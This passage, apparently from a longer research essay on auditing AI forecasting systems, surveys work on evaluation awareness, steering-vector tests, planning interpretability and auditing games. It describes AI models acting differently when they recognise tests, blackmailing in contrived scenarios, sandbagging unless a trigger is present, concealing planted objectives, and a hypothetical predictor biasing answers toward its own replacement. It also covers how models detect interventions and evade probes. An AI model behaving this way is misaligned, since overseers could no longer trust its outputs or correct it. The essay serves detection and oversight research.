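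Grader awareness also seems to be common during training. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that most long coding episodes were "grader aware" at the start of reinforcement learning for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1. A model's written reasoning may become less useful as a warning of this awareness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 ranks it among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling what appears in their own reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

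Anthropic has also tried suppressing these representations. In Claude Opus 4.6, this modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful operator instructions, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model might therefore behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. But the card also gives a more innocent explanation. Considering whether a situation is a test may help the model recognise misuse, so suppressing the representations could remove a useful ability as well as any pretence. The notes on Mythos Preview describe a similar pattern, with limited effects on deception and power-seeking.

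Despite these results, a model doesn't always behave better when it recognises a test. Google DeepMind ran Gemini 3.1 Pro through scenarios in which it could falsify records to pass an audit, open the file that held the answer to a guessing game, or blackmail an executive to avoid deletion. It behaved unethically almost as often when its reasoning clearly treated the scenario as contrived as it did overall. It behaved better when it took the scenario for a safety test or a trap, but worse when it took it for a puzzle or a simulation. These are correlations based on another Gemini model's labels, so they don't establish that the interpretation caused the behaviour. Still, an auditor shouldn't assume in advance how a predictor's answers would change if it recognised a test.

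All of these models are general-purpose assistants or agents, so their rates don't apply to a predictor trained only on settled questions. The results do show that the representations can exist and that a model's text may not reveal them.

### What the representation is evidence of

The auditor might find that the predictor's activations distinguish archived test questions from the committee's. Any capable predictor would probably make this distinction, because who asks a question, and why, is often evidence about the answer, and a network trained to use evidence will learn to detect it.

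Heidari and colleagues found support for this in Olmo, whose developers publish versions from each stage of training, including base versions that have only learned to continue text. Even the base versions separated evaluation prompts from real conversations to some extent. The next stage, training on example answers, sharpened the separation, and later stages hardly changed its direction. The representation can therefore appear without any reward for passing tests.

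Finding the representation shows that the predictor has one ingredient of selective steering and gives the auditor somewhere to intervene, but it barely changes the probability of steering. Suppose, using invented figures, that the auditor starts with a 5% probability that the predictor is honest only when tested. Every such predictor has the representation, as do 95% of honest predictors, and the probe finds it in 90% of the networks that have it. A positive finding then raises the auditor's probability from 5% to 5.2%.

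With the same figures, failing to find the representation lowers the 5% to 3.5%, and the same failure with a less sensitive probe would lower it by less. It is hard to tell whether a representation is absent or the probe missed it. In Nemotron3-49B, one of the models that Heidari and colleagues studied, the probe did well in the earliest layers (AUROC about 0.8) but fell to chance in the rest of the network. An auditor who looked only at the middle layers would have concluded that the model didn't represent the difference between the two kinds of prompt. When the researchers averaged over all the tokens instead of reading only the last one, the probe could separate the two kinds in the middle layers too.

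Researchers can also ask a predictor directly, by giving it the statement "This question is part of an audit" and recording the probability it assigns. This takes little effort, but the statement itself introduces the idea of an audit. A researcher commenting on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* similarly argued that telling a model that one of two transcripts is a test gives an upper bound on its awareness, and possibly a loose one.

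### A sharper test on settled facts

The auditor needs to know whether the reader's identity changes the forecast when it shouldn't. The auditor could check this by asking about facts that are already settled. The test below is a proposal, not an established method.

The laboratory has finished a trial of a monitor, and the auditor holds the sealed result, which is not in the predictor's training data. The predictor assesses the statement "In the trial that ended in March, the monitor cut unauthorised actions by at least half." Its answer can't change what happened in March, so this test avoids the complications of the bank example. But the answer could still influence a committee that hasn't seen the result, so a predictor that steers outcomes would have a reason to bias its answer. A fact that everybody knew wouldn't work here, because a false answer would change nobody's mind.

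The auditor gives the predictor each statement twice with the same evidence, saying once that an automated scorer will read the answer and once that the funding committee will. The shift is the log-odds of the committee answer minus the log-odds of the scorer answer.

For an honest predictor with no reason to treat the reader as evidence, the shift should be zero.

Changing the prompt may not be enough, because the predictor could classify every question about a finished trial as a test, whatever the prompt says about the committee, and answer honestly both times. The auditor therefore also changes the predictor's internal representation of the reader directly. Using separate pairs of prompts, they compute the direction that distinguishes "committee" from "scorer", then add it to the activations while the predictor answers the scorer version. They repeat the run with a few hundred random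 directions of the same length, because any change of that size may alter the answer slightly.

Here are some invented results for statements that the predictor rates at 0.60 when the reader is the scorer:

| Stated reader | Change to activations | Answer | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer | none | 0.60 | 0 |
| Committee | none | 0.45 | −0.61 |
| Scorer | committee direction added | 0.48 | −0.49 |
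| Scorer | random directions, same length | typically 0.57 to 0.63 | typically within ±0.12 |
| Committee | committee direction removed | 0.57 | −0.12 |

If ±0.12 is one standard deviation, the committee direction moves the answer about four times as far as a typical random direction. Removing the committee direction from the committee version undoes most of the prompt's effect. Together, these results would be good evidence that the predictor's representation of its reader influences its forecast of a fact the reader can't affect.

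The auditor should look at the shift on each statement as well as the average shift. A predictor that raised its forecasts for one kind of monitor and lowered them for another could have a large shift on every statement and still average zero.

### Honest reasons for a shift

Even this result wouldn't prove steering, because who is reading can be evidence about a settled fact. If the monitors in automated tests came mostly from published trials, 60% of which succeeded, and committees mostly asked about unpublished trials, 45% of which succeeded, an honest predictor with little else to go on would answer 0.60 to the scorer and 0.45 to the committee, as in the table. The intervention wouldn't separate the two explanations either, because the committee direction would also carry the information about base rates. Anthropic met the same ambiguity with Opus 4.6.

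An honest predictor might answer differently for different readers if the reader's identity is evidence about whether a statement is true. The auditor can weaken this explanation by choosing the statements first, assigning readers by coin toss, and telling the predictor how this was done. A predictor trained on ordinary text might not believe the auditor. In LawZero's proposed format, which separates facts from what people claim, the auditor could enter the coin toss as a fact. Detailed evidence about each trial also helps, because it makes the base rate matter less.

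Another safeguard is to compare readers who would see the same questions, such as the committee and the archivist who files its papers. Both would see the same mix of published and unpublished trials, so a shift in the predictor's answers between them would be much harder to explain by a difference in the questions.

Damage to the network is a less obvious explanation for the shift. A strong intervention can make a predictor worse at using evidence, and its answers may then drift towards 0.5. In the table, a drift from 0.60 to 0.48 would look much like a bias against the monitor. To tell the two apart, the auditor should include statements that the predictor rates below 0.5. For a statement at 0.30, damage would push the answer up, perhaps to 0.40, while a bias of −0.49 against monitors would lower it to 0.21. The auditor can also add the committee direction while asking about settled football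 matches. If those forecasts move as much as forecasts about monitors, the direction isn't specific to funding.

### When a network detects the intervention

The comparison with random directions assumes that the predictor responds to the content of the change, not to the fact that someone made a change. Two sets of experiments cast doubt on this assumption.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to report when a researcher had added a vector to their activations and to name the concept it stood for. Before fine-tuning, no model reported more than 8.1% of the vectors. Afterwards, the best model reported 95.5% of the vectors for concepts it hadn't seen in training, named 71.2% of the concepts correctly, and gave no false positives.

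The fine-tuned models were also selective about which vectors they detected. In one comparison of vectors with the same length, a model detected 91% of those along the direction of a logistic-regression probe and none of the random ones. Random vectors had been part of the training mix, apparently as examples to reject, which must explain some of the gap. But in the settled-facts test, a predictor with this ability could respond to the auditor's real intervention as a sign of an audit and not react to the random controls, so the comparison would be unfair even if the vectors had equal length.

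Detecting an added vector didn't help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa added vectors that pushed towards a particular wrong answer on factual questions. Averaged over several strengths, the fine-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B gave that answer 39.6% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the original. This is mildly good news for an auditor, since a model may report an intervention and still be affected by it, though nobody had trained these models to behave differently when they detected one.

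Some models can detect disturbances to their activations without being fine-tuned to do so. Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed the activations of eight ordinary models while they processed one of two sentences, either by adding random noise or by setting some of the activations to zero (dropout, which developers sometimes use in training). When asked which sentence had been disturbed, every model reached an accuracy of around 80% or more once the disturbance was strong enough, and most reached 100%. The base version of an Olmo model already had this ability. These disturbances affected every layer, so they were much broader than a single added vector.

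They also used simple comprehension questions to measure when the disturbance began to damage the models. Each of the eight models could locate the disturbance over a range of strengths at which it still answered at least 95% of these questions correctly. So even if an auditor confirms that an intervention left the predictor's other abilities intact, the predictor may still have detected the intervention.

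A fairer control would use directions with real content that ought to be irrelevant, such as whether the reader works in Montreal or Toronto. The results of Li and colleagues give another reason to use such directions. When they took the raw average differences between their paired prompts, as Heidari and colleagues did to build their probe, a single component accounted for 68 to 97% of the variation across all six states. They interpret this component as a general signal that the prompt has been modified. A committee direction built this way might consist mostly of that signal. In that case, it would outperform random directions even if it had nothing to do with committees. Subtracting what it shares with the Montreal direction would remove much of the problem.

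After each kind of intervention, the auditor could also ask the predictor how likely the statement "Someone altered the activations during this question" is to be true, and compare only interventions that receive similar probabilities. This relies on the predictor's own answers, so it would work better if the predictor was reacting innocently to the disturbance than if it was hiding something.

An average shift near zero would rule out all but a small general bias towards the committee. If the auditor used 400 statements and the shift varied between them with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average would be accurate to about ±0.05, or roughly one percentage point at a forecast of 0.60. The average would be much less useful for detecting a rare lie. If the predictor answered 399 statements honestly and gave the committee 0.2 instead of 0.6 on one, the average shift would be −0.0045, far too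 small to detect. The single shift of −1.79 would be easy to see in the individual results, provided that statement was among the 400.

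## Testing whether forecast effects influence the answer

If the predictor gives the funding committee lower forecasts than it gives an automated scorer, the auditor knows that the reader affects the forecast, but not why. The network may represent what the committee will do after reading a forecast of 0.2. In a stronger test, the auditor would change that representation and check whether the answer changes.

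Interpretability researchers have studied a simpler kind of planning, in which a language model selects a word in advance and then writes text that leads to it.

### Words chosen in advance

Research on games came first. Jenner and colleagues (2024) found mechanistic evidence of look-ahead in a chess-playing network (cited in Ma and Rui, 2026, *Where's the Plan?*). *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers probed for future moves in chess and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

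In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported planning in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used an auxiliary network, called a transcoder, to break the model's activations into features, patterns that ideally each stand for one concept. When they asked for a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model ended its second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of that line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead, and the words leading up to the rhyme also changed.

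Jacopin (2026) summarises this evidence in *Planning or Improvisation?*. The researchers tried the intervention at different points in the prompt, and it worked only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting a planned word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. But the Anthropic team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the transcoder failed to capture these features in the other poems, or the model doesn't always plan.

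Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a model is planning only if its representation of a later word causes it both to produce that word (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But it would have written "is" even without the representation, so it did no backward planning. Outcome-steering resembles backward planning because in both, the network picks its present output to suit something later.

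The clearest example is the choice between "a" and "an". Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an", but only because "accountant" comes next. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the smallest models in the family always wrote "a". Suppressing the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely. In cases where a model had failed to produce "an", multiplying those features by five made it much more likely, while multiplying random features did not help.

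The result for couplets was weaker. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time. However, the words they wrote before it did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach, so Hanna and Ameisen found forward planning but little sign of backward planning.

### When a plan is readable but unused

Ma and Rui trained probes to predict the rhyme from activations at the line break. In the largest model of each of three families, the probes did much better there than at the first word of the next line. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line used the other poem's rhyme in 63% of samples at the best layer, although with only five pairs of prompts the 95% interval is 48% to 78%. When they replaced the activations at all layers,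 the second line used the other rhyme in 67% of samples for Gemma-3-27B and in 0 to 7% for the 13 other models.

So most of these models represented the rhyme at the line break but didn't use that representation, relying instead on the last word of the first line. An auditor's probe could likewise correctly detect a forecast of the committee's reaction that has no influence on the answer.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reach the broader conclusion that implicit planning is universal in language models from about 1 billion parameters. They tested 23 models. For each pair of rhymes, they averaged the difference in activations between lines with one rhyme and lines with the other, then added that average to the model's activations at a single token. This changed both the rhyme and the words before it. They also deleted the first line and the last word of the second,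 and asked the model to complete what was left. It picked the original rhyme more often than chance, so the model must have chosen the earlier words to fit that rhyme.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a plan. In most of the 23 models, the intervention worked well only at the last word of the first line, which the model has to rhyme with. Changing "brick" into something that rhymes with "pain" at that point may be closer to editing the prompt than to editing a plan. The completion test and the result on questions with one-noun answers are harder to explain without planning. On those questions, changing the planned noun also changed the "a" or "an" before it.

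Nainani and colleagues gave Anthropic's carrot line to a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, which ended its couplet with "a crunchy habit". Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, so the model seems to have improvised. It did plan in some programming tasks. When it had to sort pairs of values by their second element, it wrote a comma partly because of a feature for the "1" that came later in the sorting instruction. When that feature was suppressed, the model closed the bracket without specifying how to sort. It also switched between planning and improvising within a single task.

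They also use a "can't say" label, for example when the later word already appears in the prompt or when an intervention produces nonsense. An auditor should have this option too, because a forced choice between "steering" and "no steering" would make some results look clearer than they are.

Jacopin looked for Anthropic's result in four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters and didn't find it. Replacing every layer's activations at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

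Jacopin's other experiments show how a strong intervention can mislead. When he injected a rhyme word at the line break, it became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end did not change. The intervention had inserted a word without changing any plan. Even random features had their largest effect at the last token before the output, because little of the network remained between them and the answer. Only the size of the effect distinguished the real features from the random ones. In two models, the real features raised the probability of the target word to 48% and 85%, while no random feature raised the probability of its own favoured word above 0.3%.

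### From a rhyme to a reader's reaction

A model that plans a rhyme writes the planned word in its output. A predictor whose goal was for a monitor to lose its funding would have to act through the committee, so it would need to forecast what the committee would do with each possible answer. The loss of funding would never appear in its output. Hanna and Ameisen raise this difficulty for hidden goals in general, which may drive a model's behaviour without producing one "smoking gun" token to trace back from. They suggest tracing back from a direction that represents a whole action, such as making a particular suggestion. For a predictor, that could be the direction that separates a low forecast from a high one.

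These planning studies show that a network can fit its current output to a later one, and that researchers can sometimes detect this when they know which word to look for. None of the studies tests whether a model chooses an output for its effect on a reader, and none examines a system that returns only probabilities.

Hanna and Ameisen also give a reason to doubt that the ability would carry over. They think models learn to plan piecemeal, task by task, wherever it reduces the training loss most. For example, models use different features to plan an article than to plan a rhyme. Planning around readers' reactions wouldn't reduce a predictor's loss on a fixed archive, so on this view the predictor probably wouldn't learn to do it. They add that training on existing text weakens the pressure to plan, since the text supplies the right next word even when the model has failed to prepare for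 it. Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs removes that help. This fits the concern about training on deployed answers, but it is a hypothesis that Hanna and Ameisen did not test.

### Changing the forecast while the question stays the same

An auditor could adapt the rhyme experiments to the safety monitor in five steps:

1. Find the representation. Write several hundred pairs of questions that differ only in what follows a low forecast. In one version the committee drops any monitor rated below 0.5, and in the other it funds the monitor regardless. The average difference in activations gives a "drop" direction.
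2. Confirm it on cases with known effects. Use new examples in which the network has to work out the committee's reaction, say from the minutes of past meetings. Then give the predictor the statement "If the published forecast is 0.2, the committee will drop the monitor" and check that adding the direction raises its probability, perhaps from 0.1 to 0.8.
3. Add the direction while the predictor answers the original question about the monitor, with the text unchanged.
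4. Measure how far the answer moves, in log-odds.
5. Repeat with directions of the same length that stand for something irrelevant, such as the day on which the committee meets.

Step 2 matters most when the result is negative. If adding the direction doesn't change what the predictor expects the committee to do, an unchanged forecast for the monitor isn't evidence either way.

An honest predictor's answer about the monitor should move no more than it does in the controls, because the committee's later decision doesn't affect how the monitor performs in its trial. Bengio and colleagues define honest answers as "entirely unaffected by a utility function of downstream effects of the answer".

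Jacopin's inserted words suggest a way this test could go wrong. In the training pairs, "the committee will drop it" goes with low forecasts, so the direction might simply push the network towards small numbers. The auditor can check by also asking about the reverse statement, that the monitor will fail to cut unauthorised actions by at least half. Here are invented answers for a monitor that the predictor rates at 0.60:

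| Condition | "Will cut by half" | "Will fail to cut by half" |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Direction biases the predictor against the monitor | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Direction pushes towards small numbers | 0.48 | 0.29 |

An auditor who asked only the first question would get 0.48 in both cases. Intervening early, at the words describing the committee, also helps, because almost any direction can change the output at the last token.

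### When an honest answer has to move

In the case of the newspaper's bank, the same test would flag every honest predictor, because an expected panic is evidence that the bank will fail, so it has to influence the answer.

The auditor can still check whether the influence has the right size. Consider the conditional statement "If the newspaper publishes 10%, the bank will fail". Say an intervention raises the predictor's probability of panic, given that publication, from almost nothing to 0.3. With the earlier failure rates of 5% in calm and 98% in a panic, an honest answer would be

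0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.98 ≈ 0.33.

If the predictor returned 0.60, something besides the changed forecast must have affected the answer, possibly the damage that a strong intervention can do.

An answer of 0.33 wouldn't show that the predictor ignores the effects of its answers, though, because the statement fixes what the newspaper publishes and leaves the predictor nothing to choose. Many real questions are poor tests for the same reason. Oesterheld and colleagues note that there is exactly one self-consistent answer when the response to predictions is weak, so that moving the published figure by one point always moves the true probability by clearly less than one point. They suggest using such a predictor only where the self-consistent answer is unique and desirable. An auditor should instead test questions where two or more answers would be correct if published, so that something has to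 determine which one the newspaper prints.

### What settles a choice between correct answers

Simulated banks are useful for this because the auditor can set how their depositors respond. Imagine one bank for which 5% and 98% are both self-consistent, and a second with the mirror-image answers, 2% and 95%. A third follows the smoother curve that Oesterheld and colleagues use, on which 10% and 90% are both self-consistent and equally predictable. A predictor that always gave a self-consistent answer, but chose between the high and low ones for their effects, would answer like this:

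| High and low answers | Favours predictable outcomes | Favours failure | Favours survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or 98% | 98% | 98% | 5% |
| 2% or 95% | 2% | 95% | 2% |
| 10% or 90% | either | 90% | 10% |

A single bank can't separate these motives, but the three together can.

A predictor might also reach a self-consistent forecast without any motive, by repeatedly correcting a provisional estimate. On the smooth curve, estimates that start below 60% end at 10%, and those that start above 60% end at 90%. The auditor should therefore vary the consequences of failure separately from the evidence in the bank's accounts, which changes the starting point.

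Banks with starting estimates near 60% are the most sensitive, because a slight push there decides the answer. Suppose the auditor creates 400 such banks, with starting estimates spread evenly from 50% to 70%. For a random half, the question adds that the bank, if it survives, will pay for a newer predictor to replace this one. The invented results are:

| Version of the question | Change to activations | Share answered 90% |
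|---|---|---|
| No mention of replacement | none | 50% |
| Survival pays for a replacement | none | 71% |
| Survival pays for a replacement | replacement direction removed | 53% |
| Survival pays for a replacement | irrelevant direction removed | 70% |

The difference of 21 percentage points is much larger than the 5 or so that chance would usually produce with 200 banks in each half. The last two rows link the difference to the network's representation of being replaced. Every answer in the table is still correct given that the newspaper publishes it, so no check of the predictor's calibration would have revealed the difference.

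This sensitivity also amplifies honest influences near 60%, which is a drawback. A bank that spends heavily on new AI systems might be slightly riskier, and if that moved an honest predictor's starting estimate from 59% to 61%, its answer would switch from 10% to 90%. The starting estimates cover 20 points, so an honest influence would have to shift them by about 4 points to switch the answers for 21% of the banks. The auditor can then ask the predictor how likely failure would be if the newspaper published nothing, and if it published each of several figures, with and without the sentence about replacement. If the sentence moves those estimates by much less than 4 points but still changes the final choice, the evidence about the bank doesn't explain the change. This check relies on further answers from the same predictor, but a predictor hiding the bias would have to keep many answers consistent.

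In LawZero's design, ordinary code chooses which answer to publish, and the network only answers conditional questions. That is an improvement, but the network could still influence the outcome by slightly distorting its answers. On the smooth curve, for published figures between 10% and 60%, the true probability of failure is at most 5.4 points below the published figure. If the network overstated its conditional answers by 5.5 points for every published figure up to 60%, the only self-consistent answer left would be 90%. The code would have to publish that figure or withhold an answer, however carefully the developers had written the rule for choosing.

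For simulated banks, the auditor knows the curve and can compare each conditional answer with it directly. For real banks, the auditor sees only whether each bank fails or survives. At probabilities around 30%, the auditor would need results from roughly 280 banks for a 5.5-point bias to reach two standard errors.

### Several routes to the same output

The test so far assumes that the auditor has found the right part of the network to change. Ma and Rui's work on Gemma-3-27B shows that this assumption can easily fail. They tried to trace the rhyme to particular attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. Replacing the output of any single head at the line break had no measurable effect, and replacing the three that attended most strongly to the rhyme word together had almost none. When they replaced the top five, the second line took the other rhyme 46%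 of the time, or 57% in a stricter version that isolated the path from the rhyme word. An auditor who tested one head at a time would have wrongly concluded that none of them mattered.

Testing every combination of heads isn't possible, because a network with 1,000 heads has about 8 trillion sets of five. To narrow the search, Ma and Rui ranked heads by their attention to the rhyme word, which worked because they knew where the information came from. Maar and colleagues found a smaller circuit in Gemma2 9B, where two heads accounted for 59 to 93% of the effect in four examples. They also suspect that some information about the rhyme bypassed the line break, because intervening there had a slightly weaker effect than intervening at the last word. Different heads mattered for question answering, so the heads found using only questions about banks might not be the ones that matter for questions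 about safety monitors.

If two routes can each bring the forecast down to 0.2, blocking only one leaves it at 0.2, so both look unimportant. The auditor could start with a much broader replacement, as Jacopin did at the line break. For every token that describes the committee, they would replace the activations at all layers with those from a run in which the committee funds every monitor. If the answer stays the same, the network probably isn't using the committee's expected reaction through those tokens. This isn't conclusive. Ma and Rui point out that replacing part of the activations can in principle have more effect than replacing all of them, if the full set brings in conflicting information. If the answer does change, the auditor learns little about the cause because the replacement changed so much at once, and narrower replacements are better for explaining the effect.

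Automated searches can also miss plans. Nainani and colleagues estimate that testing every feature at every position would take about 4.2 million tests for one prompt, even in a model with 2 billion parameters. Their method cuts this by a factor of about 10,000, partly by keeping only a set of features that recovers at least 60% of the model's original prediction. It could therefore miss a plan represented in the features it leaves out. The method also identifies a plan by the later word that a feature promotes, and a plan to influence a committee may not be tied to any such word.

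### Plans spread across many questions

A predictor with no memory can still follow the same policy every time. Suppose the laboratory asks the predictor to rate 200 proposals and funds those rated 0.5 or higher, and the predictor's best estimates are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7. If it lowers every answer by 0.02, about 10 proposals lose their funding. In a single run, a shift of 0.02 would be hard to distinguish from the effects of random directions, which might typically move an answer by 0.03.

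Pooling the runs solves this problem if the shifts are in the same direction. If the random variation is 0.03 per question, the average over 200 questions is accurate to about 0.002, so a shift of 0.02 is easy to detect. But shifts in opposite directions would cancel out, as in the tests that vary the reader. The auditor would therefore need to sort the questions by what the answers would bring about, for instance whether a proposal would make predictors easier to audit, and compare the shifts between groups. This works only if someone has thought of the right way to sort the questions.

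A published answer can also depend on many runs. When LawZero's predictor averages over explanatory statements from a second model, the choice of statements could bias the answer even if the predictor assessed each one honestly. Suppose the monitor has a 0.8 chance of success under one explanation and 0.3 under another, and the two are equally plausible. The answer should be 0.55. If the second model proposed the unfavourable explanation four times out of five and the system took a plain average, the answer would be 0.4, even though no single run of the predictor contained an error.

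The hardest case involves no forecast of effects. The simplest learners that Krueger and colleagues trained had too few parameters to model consequences, yet selection still favoured those that made their environment more predictable. A laboratory that kept whichever predictor did best on live questions could similarly end up with one that habitually discounts favourable reports about a certain kind of monitor. Changing the network's forecast of the committee's reaction would not change its answers, because the habit doesn't depend on that forecast. The auditor would have a better chance of finding the cause in the record of which predictors the laboratory kept.

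## Auditing for a hidden objective

Each test so far uses questions written to reveal a bias that someone already suspected, such as one involving the funding committee or the bank that would pay for a newer predictor. But a predictor could have learned to favour an outcome nobody thought of, such as the success of one company's monitors.

A probe detects a property its builder chose beforehand. In an audit, the investigators know only that the model might have a hidden objective, meaning an undisclosed aim that shapes its outputs. They have to form the right hypothesis about what that objective is, as well as test it.

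### From an odd habit to its cause

Investigators usually begin by looking for strange behaviour and guessing at explanations. They then search the training data and the activations for supporting evidence, and finish with an intervention that should change the behaviour if the explanation is right. The order varies, and investigators often use the results of one step to guide another.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One prompt mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian. It still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", so that word wasn't the cause. A tool that describes activations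 in words suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker before the word appeared. Four other transcripts, each with a different language, showed the same pattern. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language, and later found such examples in the data.

An intervention may settle the matter when the data can't. In another experiment, the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The same tool described the model as knowing that even numbers earned a reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them at a single point in the prompt. This made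 the model give odd numbers much more often than adding a random vector did. Neither "reward" nor "penalty" is a number, so the edit probably changed what the model represented about the reward rather than just promoting a particular answer.

### One objective, four teams

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. Three teams did, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). All four teams studied the same model, so the result is not a general success rate.

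The objective was to get high scores from the reward model, the automated scorer that grades a model's answers during reinforcement learning, even where those scores were wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how researchers planted this objective in the version they audited, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model was first trained on synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford paper listing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. For example, reward models were said to give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

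Noticing chocolate in odd recipes would have revealed only a habit. To find the objective, a team had to connect the chocolate with the missing medical advice and recognize that the model predicted both would score well.

According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success in early audits of this model depended crucially on access to its training data. Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents and gave them a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into learned features. The agents succeeded when the autoencoder's own training data included the fictional documents and failed when it didn't. The autoencoder may therefore have served partly as an indirect way to search for incriminating documents.

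Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents could identify the objective without any training data when they used the tool that describes activations in words. Sparse autoencoders, this time trained only on generic text, didn't reliably help.

Agents that could search only the pretraining data did better than agents that could search all the training data. Those with full access assumed that the problem came from later training and looked mainly there, but the fictional paper was in the pretraining data. An auditor who checked only a predictor's final fine-tuning could make the same mistake.

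### Fifty-six models with something to hide

AuditBench tests auditing tools on many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, scepticism about AI regulation, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and hard-coding the answers to programming tests. They made four versions of each, or 56 models in total. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations, and half from synthetic documents describing it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate corrected replies or by a method that also penalised confessions.

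The investigator was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

Five of the tools were white-box. On models trained on documents and corrected replies, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations and corrected replies, they made almost no difference (34.4% against 33.5%). When training had also penalised confessions, the agent did worse with white-box tools than without them. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with chat alone:

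| Source of the behaviour | Imitated corrected replies | Also penalised for confessing |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Example conversations | about 0 | −3.8 |

The averages hide large differences between tools. One white-box tool, which adds a vector meant to make the model more honest, did 11 points worse than chat alone on the group where white-box tools helped. The other four averaged about 51%.

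Black-box tools did best when a second model wrote many varied prompts for them. The most successful tool gave the audited model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format, and reached 58.0%. Having the audited model write the user's next message gave 53.2%, and supplying the opening words of its reply gave 51.6%. Without the second model's help, these three methods were no better than chat. Most of the gain came from models trained on documents, where text continuation succeeded in more than 80% of runs. This makes sense, because those models had learned their behaviour from raw text. On models trained on conversations and penalised for confessing, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

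An agent can also fail to use a tool or the good evidence it reveals. Agents that had the basic text-continuation tool never tried it in two-thirds of runs. For the model that hard-codes test answers, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agents still asked generic questions about puzzles and code. With the honesty vector, models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agents followed these false leads. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might do better, so a failed audit partly reflects the agent's ability.

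One planted behaviour resembles the laboratory's worry about its funding committee. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Chatting with the model rarely exposed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the agent had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

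That trick won't work on a predictor that only returns probabilities, because it can't write a user's message. The other two leading methods also need a model that writes text. An auditor might still use them on a predictor built from a language model, such as the one Wen and colleagues fine-tuned from GPT-4.1. For a predictor that never learned to write, the closest substitute is to generate thousands of varied statements with a second model and look for patterns in the probabilities the predictor assigns them.

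### When some of the models are innocent

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so success rates on it don't measure how often auditors accuse innocent models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included innocent models in a game run with the UK's AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. The other three were innocent, but two had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the underperformers using transcripts, prompting and deception probes.

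The second team judged one model in five correctly. It gave each of the three innocent models a probability above 90% of underperforming on purpose. It gave Cedar, which underperformed on many tasks, only 25%. It also recommended Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. Cedar had learned to imitate a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. The probes pointed to Cedar, but they also reacted to harmless behaviors in other models, so the team didn't rely on them.

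The team then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct example made Cedar's scores jump, and the team raised its probability that Cedar was underperforming to 96%. But the same training sometimes raised the scores of models that were not underperforming. The team lowered its probability for Oak, the other underperformer, from 93% to 49%, and finished with two correct judgements out of five. It had run out of time to train Oak on the one task where Oak underperformed, which Taylor and colleagues think would probably have exposed it. They give no error rates because they had only ten models across two games and a single investigating team.

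An auditor could try something similar on a predictor by training a copy on settled questions about AI safety methods and checking whether its other forecasts in the field change sharply. One example would be far from enough, because an outcome is only weak evidence of what the probability should have been. Even if a monitor turned out to work, the right forecast might have been 0.4. The questions would also have to come from the field where the predictor might be distorting its forecasts, because in the game, training on tasks where a model already did its best neither removed the underperformance elsewhere nor revealed it.

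### General-purpose readers

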